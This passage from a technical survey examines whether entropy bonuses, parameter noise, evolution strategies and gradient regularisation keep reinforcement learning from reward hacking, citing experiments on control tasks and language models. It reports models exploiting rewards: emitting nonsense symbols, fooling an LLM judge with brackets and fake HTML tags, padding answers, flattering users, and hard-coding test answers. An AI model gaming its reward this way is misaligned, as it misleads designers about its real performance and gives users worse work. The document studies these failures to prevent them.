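Action entropy removed the local optimum only at a weight of 0.5, which lowered the return by 7.7. The policy at the remaining optimum had a return only 1.9 higher than that of the local optimum. Position entropy removed the local optimum while lowering the return by 0.1, presumably because it directly encourages the car to visit the other valley. However, Bolland and colleagues had to estimate the position bonus by simulation for every setting of the policy, which would not scale to complex problems. They suggest changing the weights during training, so that the objective is smooth early on and accurate later.

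The second experiment used a corridor of 15 tiles with a reward of 100 at the far end. At each step the agent stayed where it was with probability 0.7, whichever way it tried to go. Its policy had one parameter, the probability of going right, and the return had a single optimum even without an entropy bonus. But an agent that mostly went left rarely reached the reward in a batch of eight runs, and when no run reached it, the estimated gradient of the return was zero. The entropy bonus still gave a gradient, because it pushed the policy towards going left and right equally often, and this made an update in the correct direction more likely.

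In the corridor, the added randomness helped the agent find the intended reward. It would also help an agent find an exploit that its current policy rarely reaches, so an entropy bonus can make the first exploit happen sooner even when τ is high enough to keep the exploit rare afterwards.

### Convergence with an entropy bonus

In ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax policy, a rare action's score changes slowly because the update includes the action's probability. Natural policy gradient rescales the update and removes that factor. With an entropy bonus and step size η, the one-step version is

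new π(a) ∝ π(a)^(1 − ητ) exp(η r(a)).

The exponential favours actions with high rewards, while the power slightly below 1 pulls all the probabilities closer together.

Starting from equal probabilities, t updates of this rule produce exactly the softmax policy with temperature τ/(1 − (1 − ητ)ᵗ). The policy therefore cools from a very high temperature towards τ, passing through the stages in the first table. With η = 1 and τ = 0.02, the intended actions overtake the useless ones at update 3, peak at about 94% near update 9, and fall behind the exploit at update 31. Without a bonus, the exploit takes the lead at update 24, so a weak bonus only delays it. With τ = 0.1, the policy never cools enough for the exploit to take the lead.

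Cen and colleagues proved that, with exact values, the method converges to the regularised optimum at an exponential rate in tasks of any length. The number of updates needed for an error of ε grows as log(1/ε)/(ητ), compared with 1/ε in the corresponding result without a bonus. For a given step size η, a larger τ speeds up convergence, but the policy it converges to falls further short of the highest reward. With approximate values, the method converges at the same rate until the error reaches a floor that depends on how inaccurate the values are.

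The bonus also makes the optimal policy unique, so the starting probabilities have no lasting effect. When two behaviours are equally rewarded, training without a bonus makes the more common one even more common, while training with a bonus gives them shares proportional to their sizes. This is useful if the designer is worried about bad starting probabilities, but it would also undo the benefit of choosing them carefully.

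These proofs cover only policies with a separate entry for every state and action. A sampled run also can't update an action it has never tried, however much the exact formula would raise it. In theory, a policy with separate entries ends up at the exploit if τ is below the crossover temperature.

### When smoothing removes the right answer

Smoothing replaces each policy's score with an average over nearby actions. A bell-shaped peak of height h and width w, averaged over Gaussian noise of width σ, shrinks to a height of

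h × w/√(w² + σ²).

If the action is a single number, noise as wide as a reward peak lowers the peak by 29%. With ten action dimensions, this reduction compounds across all ten, and the peak loses 97% of its height. Noise can therefore remove most of the reward from a narrow correct solution as well as from a narrow exploit.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) showed in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that this averaging follows the equation for heat spreading through a material. Action noise plays the role of time in this equation, and sharp features fade first. They trained the Hopper robot to stand still at four fixed noise levels, with five random seeds each. Training succeeded with σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. It failed with σ = 0.005 because the objective was still too jagged, and with σ = 5 because the noise smoothed away the solution.

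Wang and colleagues also give the example of a quadrotor, simplified to a flat drone with two propellers that must push equally hard or the drone will flip. The correct policy is a spike in the objective. When they started training at that policy, performance collapsed after one epoch and never recovered. Better search could not have helped, because the agent started at the correct policy and the noisy objective moved it away.

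Lowering the noise later can restore the spike, but the policy may not return to it. Reducing noise corresponds to running the heat equation backwards, which is unstable because tiny differences in the smoothed objective can become large differences in the sharp one. If the original objective is very jagged, two runs with nearly identical policies at high noise may therefore end with different policies as the noise falls.

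These experiments used fixed noise and no entropy bonus. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) showed that the bonus can mislead even an agent that learns perfectly. In its two-step example, every action is a number between −1 and 1. A first action below zero leads to a good state, where a second action within 0.1 of zero gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −20. A first action of zero or above leads to a bad state, where any second action gives −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and then choose an action within 0.1 of zero.

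With τ = 1, the formula for reward and size instead gives the bad state the higher value. The precise actions in the good state span a length of 0.2, so that state is worth about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61. The actions in the bad state span a length of 2, so that state is worth about −1 + log 2 = −0.31. With a discount factor of 0.99, these values become −0.603 and −0.304, as Zhang and colleagues report. The preference reverses at τ = 2/log 10 = 0.87, which is again the reward gap divided by the log of the size ratio.

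When trained on the example, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which includes the entropy bonus in its estimates of future reward, learned to enter the bad state. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, ran without a bonus and learned the correct plan. The mean of SAC's Gaussian policy was in the middle of the wrong half, so switching off the noise would not have corrected the policy. In the example with 1,001 separate actions, by contrast, a greedy policy returns to the highest reward.

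Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for any task, adding certain states leaves the ordinary optimal policy unchanged but makes the policy that is optimal under the bonus as bad as the worst policy in the original task. The proof constructs these traps deliberately, so it isn't evidence of how often they occur.

The experiments suggest that an entropy bonus can mislead the agent in control problems. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a realistic quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. In the vehicle task, SAC overvalued an action that took the car further from the track, because the states it led to allowed many different actions. SAC did better than PPO on Acrobot, Hopper and an obstacle task, where PPO got stuck in front of a wall and SAC found a way round it.

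SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the bonus was responsible. A modified SAC gives stronger evidence. It learned a second set of ratings without the entropy term and used those wherever the two sets differed too much, which improved performance on both the vehicle and the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues don't propose it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the ratings properly is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

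### Protection against errors in the reward

The preference for large groups of actions does give some protection against a wrong reward. Suppose the true reward of action a is r(a) − Δ(a), where Δ(a) is how much the proxy overstates it. If Δ were itself the reward, no policy could score more than τ log Σ exp(Δ(a)/τ) with the bonus included. For every policy, then,

average of Δ + τH ≤ τ log Σ exp(Δ(a)/τ).

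The policy that is optimal under the proxy scores τ log Σ exp(r(a)/τ), again including the bonus. Subtracting the first expression from the second cancels the entropy term and leaves

average true reward ≥ τ log [Σ exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Δ(a)/τ)].

In the example with 1,001 actions, let the exploit have a true reward of 0, so that Δ is 1 for the exploit and 0 for everything else:

| τ | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
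|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The guarantee is strongest in the middle of the useful range. It also depends on the error affecting few actions. If the 100 actions with a reward of 0.8 were the worthless ones, the guarantee at τ = 0.1 would fall from 0.26 to 0.007.

The link between entropy maximisation and robustness is well established. Zhang and colleagues cite Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, for the claim that entropy maximisation solves robust versions of control problems. Bolland and colleagues mention the related interpretations of entropy regularisation as robust optimisation and as a two-player game in which the opponent can be thought of as altering the rewards.

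Eysenbach and Levine claim that maximum-entropy RL solves only some robust RL problems, and the kind of robustness matters too. In the quadrotor task, the reward was correct and the policy needed precision, so protection against reward errors didn't help. In the one-step bound, the policy gives up some proxy reward for this protection whether or not the reward is wrong.

### Constant, decayed and automatically tuned weights

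Policy gradient methods tend to become greedier on their own, but according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), some hold the amount of exploration constant or lower it on a schedule.

A constant τ suits a designer who wants the bonus to keep limiting an exploit. It has to lie within the useful range, and it only works if the deployed policy keeps sampling its actions at random. The right value also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the task unchanged but multiplies both ends of the range by ten, so a τ copied from another project may be far too weak or too strong. Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 for SAC on all six of their main tasks, although the rewards ranged from small penalties for distance to 500 points for reaching a goal. Using the same τ for such different rewards may explain some of the differences between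 tasks.

A decaying τ suits a designer who trusts the reward and wants help with the search. It smooths the objective early on and removes the distortion later, as in the gridworld of Ahmed and colleagues. If the reward is hackable, the decay does the most damage at the end. In the worked example, a policy that keeps up with a decay from 0.5 to 0.02 moves from useless actions to intended ones and then to the exploit. By then, the agent will already have experience of the exploit, which it samples in about 7% of attempts when τ reaches 0.1.

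With automatic tuning, the designer sets a target for the policy's average entropy instead of setting the weight τ. The algorithm raises τ when entropy is below the target and lowers τ when entropy is above it. The designer no longer has to account for the units of the reward, but has to decide how random a good policy should be. In the worked example, the entropy at τ = 0.1 is 4.56, close to log 100 = 4.61, the entropy of a policy that chooses uniformly among the 100 intended actions. A reasonable target is therefore the log of the number of acceptable actions, if the designer can estimate that number.

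A single entropy target for the whole task is a compromise, since a robot may need great precision at one moment and almost none at the next. When Zhang and colleagues ran SAC with an automatically tuned entropy weight, it did better on some of the tasks that need precision, but not all, and it still didn't beat PPO on those tasks.

*Yahtzee* (Pape, 2026) studies a small case where the reward is correct and the best possible result is known. Perfect solo play of this 13-turn dice game averages 254.59 points. Pape trained agents with three policy gradient methods, examined entropy regularisation among other design choices, and tracked the policy's entropy to detect early collapse. The best agent, trained with A2C, had a median score of 241.78.

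All of Pape's agents struggled with the long-term strategy of scoring at least 63 points across the six number categories, which earns a player 35 extra points. The best agent managed this in only 24.9% of games, and the agents relied too much on four of a kind instead. Pape attributes the problem to exploration and to the difficulty of crediting early decisions for a reward that arrives much later. An action-entropy bonus is probably a poor remedy, because it encourages variety in each decision separately, while the 35 points depend on a consistent plan over many turns. A bonus for varied actions was similarly inefficient at getting Bolland and colleagues' car over the hill.

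For a new task, it makes sense to train with several values of τ, each about three times the last, and to record proxy reward, true reward and entropy for each. If true reward rises while proxy reward falls as τ increases, the bonus is probably suppressing an exploit. If both fall, the intended behaviour may be the narrower optimum, or τ may be above its useful range. As with epsilon, the designer should also test each policy with its randomness switched off. If this reveals an exploit that sampling had kept rare, the designer must either keep the randomness in deployment or correct the reward and train again.

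## Noise in the parameters and the search for flat optima

Epsilon-greedy exploration and the entropy bonus both add randomness to the agent's choice at every step. A designer can instead perturb the policy's parameters once and keep them fixed for a whole episode. Some researchers hope that this noise also protects against reward hacking, because an exploit that depends on precise parameters would stop working when they shift.

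### Fresh noise or one perturbation per episode

Suppose a robot on a line moves left or right at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If it draws a new amount at every step, the moves mostly cancel, and after 100 steps its position has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. If it draws one amount and repeats it for the whole episode, the standard deviation is 100. Parameter noise works like the single draw because the perturbed policy maps states to actions in the same way throughout the episode. The agent therefore tries a different policy instead of adding separate noise to each action of the current one.

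This makes long behaviours much easier to find. Epsilon-greedy exploration almost never takes ten specific actions in a row that the agent doesn't already prefer. But if one shift in the parameters would make the agent prefer the right action at all ten steps, parameter noise finds the behaviour as often as it produces that shift, regardless of the number of steps. Parameter noise helps most with repetitive behaviour, so it could help an agent discover circling for power-ups as well as driving laps.

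In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) added parameter noise to several existing algorithms, including DQN. The same amount of noise can change a policy's behaviour drastically or hardly at all, so they continually adjusted it to keep the perturbed policy's actions at a set distance from the unperturbed policy's. On HalfCheetah, agents with action noise learned to flip onto their backs and wriggle forwards. Agents with parameter noise began the same way but soon found a better way to move. Better search helped here because wriggling earned less reward than running. On Hopper and Walker2d, the two kinds of noise did about equally well.

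In a language model every token is an action, so action noise can produce something odd at any point in an answer. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, argue that this promotes reward hacking, because a single hacking token can be enough. If a nonsense symbol has a probability of 0.001 at each token, it appears in 18% of 200-token answers. A model with perturbed parameters that always writes its most probable token produces the symbol only if the perturbation has made that symbol the most probable token at some point in the answer.

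The usual objection to parameter noise is that a model has too many parameters to explore. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, in which the amount of exploration needed with parameter noise grows with the square of the number of parameters. With action noise, it grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the episode's length. By that analysis, parameter noise suits small policies with long episodes and looks hopeless for a model with billions of parameters.

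Parameter noise can also be used only to collect data. In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), each perturbed copy of a language model writes one answer, and a policy gradient method then uses the group of answers to update the unperturbed model. The noise produces varied answers, but the training objective is not the average reward of the perturbed copies, so there is no direct reason to expect training to favor parameters that tolerate noise.

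### Average reward over a cloud of parameters

Evolution strategies (ES) is a training method that does put parameter noise into the objective. If R(θ) is the average reward of a policy with parameters θ, ES maximises

J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε),

where ε is a random vector with one standard bell-curve draw for each parameter, and σ sets the size of the cloud of policies around θ. At each update, the algorithm draws N perturbations, runs the policy with each one and records the rewards. It standardises those rewards as GRPO does within a group of answers. Then it moves the parameters by

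θ ← θ + η (1/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ,

where zᵢ is the standardised reward of perturbation i and η is the step size. Perturbations that scored above average pull the centre towards them, and those that scored below average push it away.

The same two flat-topped peaks illustrate the effect of the averaging. The exploit is 10 high and 0.2 wide, centred at position 0, and the hill is 6 high and runs from position 1 to position 5.

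| Size of the cloud, σ | Average reward, centred on the exploit | Average reward, centred on the hill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.7 |

With σ = 1, only 8% of the cloud lands on the exploit, which contributes 0.8 to the average reward. The other 0.95 comes from perturbations that reach the hill. The hill has the higher average reward once σ exceeds about 0.12. At σ = 1, the average reward rises all the way from the exploit to the middle of the hill, so ES would leave the exploit even if it started there.

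To escape the exploit, the cloud has to be wide compared with the gap between the exploit and the hill, as well as with the exploit's peak. If the hill ran from 3 to 7 instead, a cloud with σ = 1 that started on the exploit would stay there, because too few perturbations would reach the hill to outweigh those that hit the exploit. A cloud with σ = 2 would escape.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues tested this on two-parameter landscapes in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2018). In "Fleeting Peaks", reward rises to the right, but small local peaks interrupt the slope. ES with σ = 0.16 passed over them and reached the highest region. With σ = 0.048 it moved from peak to peak and got stuck on the last one, and with σ = 0.002 it stopped at the first, as ordinary gradient ascent did.

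In "Narrowing Path", the reward also rises to the right, but along a path that gets thinner. Gradient ascent followed the path to the end, but ES with σ = 0.12 stopped early because, further along, too many of its perturbed parameters fell off the path. If the intended behaviour were at the end of the path, the noise would keep the agent from reaching it.

The "Donut" landscape has a hole with zero reward in the middle of a high ring. With σ = 0.16, ES centred its cloud of perturbed parameters in the hole, since most perturbations then landed on the ring. Someone who deployed the unperturbed parameters would get the worst policy in the neighbourhood, which is another reason to test a policy with its noise switched off.

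Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. They compared ES with a genetic algorithm, which mutates policies and keeps the best, and with TRPO, a policy gradient method. They took ten networks from each method, all scoring about 6,000, and perturbed each one 1,000 times with the noise that ES had used in training (σ = 0.02). They measured robustness as the median score after perturbation divided by the original score.

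The ES networks were significantly more robust than the others. Their robustness probably comes from the objective, because the genetic algorithm also perturbs parameters but doesn't reward a policy for the scores of its neighbours. Parameter noise isn't the only thing that affects robustness, since TRPO never perturbs parameters and its networks were still more robust than the genetic algorithm's. The experiment supports the claim that ES finds flatter solutions, but it doesn't show whether ES avoids exploits, because there was no exploit to find and all of the networks did the intended task.

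### Training a language model to be brief

Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of ES and policy gradients on reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, using a reward that depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. They used two training prompts, one of which asked for 3 + 5, and eight test prompts. They ran each setting for 1,000 iterations with four random seeds.

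Some of the GRPO runs had a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. With a KL weight of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes learned to answer in short strings of nonsense symbols, but larger weights prevented this. ES never produced such answers, even without a KL penalty.

| Method | KL weight | Average reward | KL divergence from the original model | Nonsense symbols |
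|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The averages leave out runs that hacked the reward, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs that did not. Four clean ES runs at one setting are also weak evidence, because they would occur about 6% of the time even if ES hacked the reward in half of all runs. The eight clean runs across both ES settings rule out a hacking rate above about 31% with 95% confidence.

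Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that sampling every token gives the model extra chances to produce a hacking token. The second is that ES optimises a distribution of models, and a hacked solution usually doesn't have good solutions around it.

The reward itself complicates the second explanation. The answer to 3 + 5 is one character long, so any single character earns full reward, and far more characters are wrong than right. The exploit therefore covers a broader region of possible answers than the correct answer does. It could still be narrow in parameter space, if few small changes to a pretrained model make a nonsense symbol more likely than an 8.

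But in that case the first explanation may be enough. The perturbed models in ES generated their most probable tokens, while GRPO sampled. Starting frequencies matter most when two behaviours are tied, and the ES models would have started with almost no nonsense. The experiment changed the location of the noise, the sampling and the update rule all at once. Running ES with sampled answers, or with a much smaller σ, would help separate the explanations.

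In a second task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. ES raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters from 0.1% to 14.4%, while GRPO reached at most 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model this weak rarely samples a correct answer, so GRPO has little to reinforce, whereas a perturbation can produce a slightly better model. This helps ES learn intended behaviour, but it can also lead ES to exploits that the original model would hardly ever sample.

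### Replications and objections from 2026

Later work confirms that ES can train language models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared ES with GRPO on four tasks, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With 300 iterations, ES did better than GRPO on all four. On Countdown, ES reached 75.1% after 100 iterations and 78.6% after 300, against 74.5% for GRPO.

However, ES moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have little effect on the task, and along those the update is pure noise. After T updates of a model with d parameters, the random part has a length of about

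η √(dT/N).

With the settings used (η = 0.00075, N = 30, and d about 4 billion), the predicted distance is 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00, so nearly all of the movement was random.

Hoy and colleagues averaged the parameters of the ES and GRPO models in various proportions and found no drop in accuracy between them. On these tasks, both methods had apparently reached different parts of one broad region. This doesn't fit the claim that ES finds a different kind of solution, with GRPO on a sharp peak and ES on a distant hill, although that claim might hold for runs in which GRPO had learned an exploit.

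Models trained with ES also didn't always stay close to the original model's behaviour. When Hoy and colleagues trained on the four tasks in sequence, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. They conclude that the low KL divergence Qiu and colleagues reported is not universal.

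*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger criticism stated in its title. It also objects that Qiu and colleagues worked mostly with one dataset and did not thoroughly examine how models degrade as training continues. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) disagree that large parameter changes imply forgetting. They trace the gains on the trained task to a small set of larger changes, and attribute the earlier results to overfitting to small training sets.

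Ba and colleagues also found that ES keeps a wider range of correct solutions. They measured how often at least one of 16 or 32 sampled answers was correct. After training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GRPO did worse than the original model on both measures in 15 of 18 comparisons, while ES improved both on average. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports the same pattern, and found that ES left fewer problems that the model could solve before training but not after. A policy that keeps several ways of solving a problem may be less likely to learn only an exploit, but these tests measured only whether answers were correct.

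A more basic objection, raised in *Hyper-ES* (2026), is that random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular to the useful one. The paper concludes that direct ES is ineffective and unstable for language models. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, including Qiu, 2026) makes the same calculation but reaches a different conclusion. In its simplified model, an update moves a distance η along the useful direction and about η√(d/N) sideways. With d = 7 billion parameters and N = 30 perturbations, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as large. This sideways movement does little harm if the reward barely changes in most directions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, describing pretrained models as sitting in a broad basin where only a few directions matter for a task.

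Dailey and colleagues also reported a result that complicates the argument from flatness. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles with σ = 0.001, one of the values Qiu and colleagues had used. For most of the run, all 30 perturbed copies scored worse than the unperturbed model, yet that model kept improving. By iteration 500, the perturbed copies scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model. The model was therefore not at a flat optimum, at least at the scale of the noise used to train it.

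They explain the improvement with the geometry of high dimensions. A random perturbation of 7 billion parameters has a length of about 83,700σ, give or take 0.7σ, so all the copies move almost the same distance. If the reward curves downwards about equally in every direction, they all lose about the same amount. Standardising the rewards removes that common loss and leaves the differences that show which directions are better.

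This suggests a limit on how well ES can avoid sharp optima. For small σ, the average over the cloud is approximately

J(θ) ≈ R(θ) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the curvatures of R at θ).

The curvatures are negative around a peak, so the second term penalizes sharpness. But if their sum is the same everywhere, the penalty is constant and doesn't affect where training goes. ES favors flat regions only to the extent that sharpness varies, and it has to detect that variation from 30 noisy samples. With a much smaller σ, the perturbed copies were sometimes better than the original, but training made less progress, so a designer can't simply reduce σ until the copies stay on the peak.

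The 2026 studies are mostly about accuracy, coverage, forgetting and geometry, so the evidence that ES leads to reward hacking less often still comes largely from the conciseness experiment.

### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

Gradient regularization seeks flat regions without random perturbations. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

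J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where J is now the ordinary average proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient and γ is the weight of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they calculate the gradient at the current parameters and again after a small step along it. On one of their maths tasks, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

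The gradient is zero at the top of every smooth peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty has to work on the way up. With a single parameter, the penalised slope is

J′ × (1 − 2γJ″),

where J′ is the slope and J″ the curvature. At the foot of a narrow peak the slope steepens quickly, which makes J″ large and positive. For a bell-shaped peak 10 high with a width of 0.1, it reaches 446. For a hill 6 high with a width of 2, it reaches only 0.67. With γ = 0.01, the factor in brackets is then −7.9 at the foot of the peak and 0.99 at the foot of the hill. Training turns back from the peak and climbs the hill almost as before.

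Near the top of the peak, however, the curvature is about −1,000 and the factor is 21, so the penalty strengthens the push towards the top. In this example, gradient regularization can keep a policy from starting up a narrow exploit, but it won't move a policy off one it has already climbed. Real training is noisier and has far more dimensions, so the policy may not behave this neatly.

Ackermann and colleagues connect flatness with reward accuracy in three steps. They begin with the established result that gradient regularization favours flat optima in parameter space. They call an optimum flat if no parameter change up to a certain size reduces the average reward by more than a set amount.

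If the policy is a Gaussian with fixed noise, a small change in its parameters shifts its average action by a limited distance. At a flat optimum, the reward therefore changes little when the actions shift. If the proxy reward is also smooth, the policy will rarely sample two nearby actions with very different proxy rewards (a "sharp pair").

The last step assumes that the true reward changes gradually, by at most L per unit of distance between actions. Then a sharp pair must be an error in the proxy. For two actions at most δ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, with K greater than Lδ, they prove that

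extra loss ≥ 2 (s(K) − s(Lδ))² × (probability of a sharp pair).

Here s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. The extra loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts those preferences than the true reward would. If K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and 10% of pairs are sharp, the proxy predicts at least a 95% preference for each sharp pair when the true figure is at most 62%, and the extra loss is at least 0.022.

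The inequality shows that sharp pairs imply an inaccurate reward, but a reward without sharp pairs can still be wrong. For example, a proxy that gives every answer the same score is perfectly flat, but its scores can't be used to tell which answer is better.

The assumptions also fit text poorly, because the argument needs a distance between answers and language models choose discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using a distance in meaning. But changing 42 to 41 in a maths answer is a tiny edit that can remove all of the true reward, and they accept that reasoning tasks may break the assumption. The theory is best taken as a reason to try the method, and most of the evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

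### Results for reward models, rules and judges

The first experiments used reference resets, a variant of the KL penalty that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model supplied the true reward, and a smaller model trained on its preferences supplied the proxy. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient norm jumped. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the optimum and the proxy's prediction error fell together.

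Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness directly, as the largest loss of reward among 32 random perturbations, so there is good evidence that resets led to flatter regions. It is less clear that flatness caused the accuracy, because both changed as the policy stabilized. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for one billion-parameter model, and made a large difference for two of the other three models. For the fourth, the rate fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty alone did not match the resets.

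They then trained chat models against a learned reward model with explicit gradient regularization and no KL penalty. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 44.2% without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The advantage of gradient regularization was largest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better. They stopped these runs early based on the win rate, which uses information from outside the proxy, and this early stopping would itself limit the damage from hacking.

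The most striking results came from GSM8K, where the researchers could check every answer. One set of runs used a rule-based reward for correctness and format. In another, a small language model judged correctness on a scale of 1 to 5, with the true answer in front of it. The table gives accuracy on the test problems:

| Model size and reward | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
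|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rules | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, rules | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the models learned to exploit the judge by writing many brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model finished far worse than before training. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, which fits the idea that the exploit was a sharp optimum. Gradient regularization prevented the collapse, but both models still scored lower than they did with the rules.

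The rule-based results are less clearly about reward hacking. Without regularization, the smaller model focused on the easy points for format rather than on correct answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept rising. With gradient regularization, accuracy improved on both the hardest and easiest fifths. Ackermann and colleagues regard this focus on easy rewards as a kind of hacking. But a model that solves easy problems correctly is doing what the designer wants, so in that case the method may just be making training more stable.

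### Entropy and flatness

An entropy bonus may also lead to flat optima. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier observations that maximum-entropy solutions lie in flat regions and extends that work with measures of a policy's complexity. It also cites theoretical work showing that maximum-entropy policies tolerate certain changes in the environment's dynamics.

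Tolerance to such changes helps a robot on a slippery floor, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate, so the robot can exploit the reward as reliably there as on a dry floor.

### Are exploits really sharp?

Everything so far depends on exploits being narrower than intended behaviour. The brackets and HTML tags that fooled the judge are the best evidence for this, because the gradient norm rose at the same time as the hacking. A judge that is right about most answers could plausibly fail on a few odd ones. Ackermann and colleagues do not claim that their method avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong. They warn that if such regions exist, the method could even cause reward hacking, and monitoring the gradient norm would be misleading. They had not come across a proxy reward with this problem.

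For example, suppose a reward model adds 0.001 for every word, whatever the quality of the answer. Padding an answer with 300 extra words adds 0.3 to its reward, which may be enough to beat a better, shorter answer. But adding a 15-word sentence changes the reward by only 0.015, so there are no sharp pairs. If the bonus also increases linearly as the parameters move towards longer answers, it has no curvature for gradient regularization to penalise. ES doesn't penalise it either, because the average of a linear function over symmetric noise is its value at the centre. Under both methods, the model could keep getting more verbose until something else stopped it.

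The optimum for flattery could be broader still. A model that agrees with the user can apply one simple rule in nearly every conversation, and thousands of wordings would earn a high reward from a judge that favors agreement. Correcting the user requires knowing what is wrong in each case. If noise slightly damages the model's knowledge, its corrections get worse, but its flattery works as well as before.

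The self-praise that Wang, Hao and colleagues' biased judge rewarded comes close to this. With a fixed bonus, the reward jumps where the judge first detects the shortcut and stays flat over a broad area beyond that point. Their results show that models learn exploits that many different answers can trigger, but they did not measure sharpness, so the results do not show that those exploits are flat in parameter space.

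Correct behaviour, however, is often narrow, as it was for the quadrotor. A proof fails if one step is wrong. In the C compiler task, if noise corrupted one entry in the agent's lookup table, the program would probably fail one visible test. An error in the parser of a genuine compiler could make it fail most of them. A search for programs that tolerate small changes might well select the table over the compiler.

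The same behaviour can be sharper or flatter depending on which parameters produce it. Suppose a policy depends on the product of two parameters, a and b. With a = b = 1, adding 0.1 to b raises the product by 10%. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the policy is the same, but adding 0.1 to b doubles the product. Similarly, in the humanoid experiment, networks with the same architecture and score differed greatly in how well they withstood noise. If an exploit earns enough reward, training with parameter noise may therefore make it robust to that noise instead of eliminating it.

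A designer can test whether a known exploit is more sensitive to parameter noise than the intended behaviour. The test needs one set of parameters that produces each behaviour, taken from earlier runs or from fine-tuning on examples. At each of several noise levels σ, the designer perturbs both sets about 30 times and compares their average proxy rewards. If the exploit scores higher without noise but lower at some σ, training with noise at that level would tend to favour the intended behaviour. If the exploit scores higher at every σ until both behaviours fail, parameter noise won't remove it and the reward needs fixing. Dailey and colleagues found that even a well-trained model can lose a lot of reward under noise, so the difference between the two behaviours is more useful than the size of either drop.

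## Getting out after the policy has settled

A settled policy does nearly the same thing on every attempt, so training has almost no other behaviour to compare it with. This is true whether the policy has settled on an exploit, another poor local optimum or what the designer wanted.

### Why the learning signal disappears

Suppose a language model in GRPO training answers a prompt eight times, and every answer uses the same exploit and earns a reward of 0.9. All eight advantages are zero, as they are in any group with identical rewards.

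The signal returns only when a group contains something different. If a better behaviour has probability 0.0001, only about one in every 625 groups of 16 contains it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*: with rewards of 0 and 1, the plain policy gradient estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

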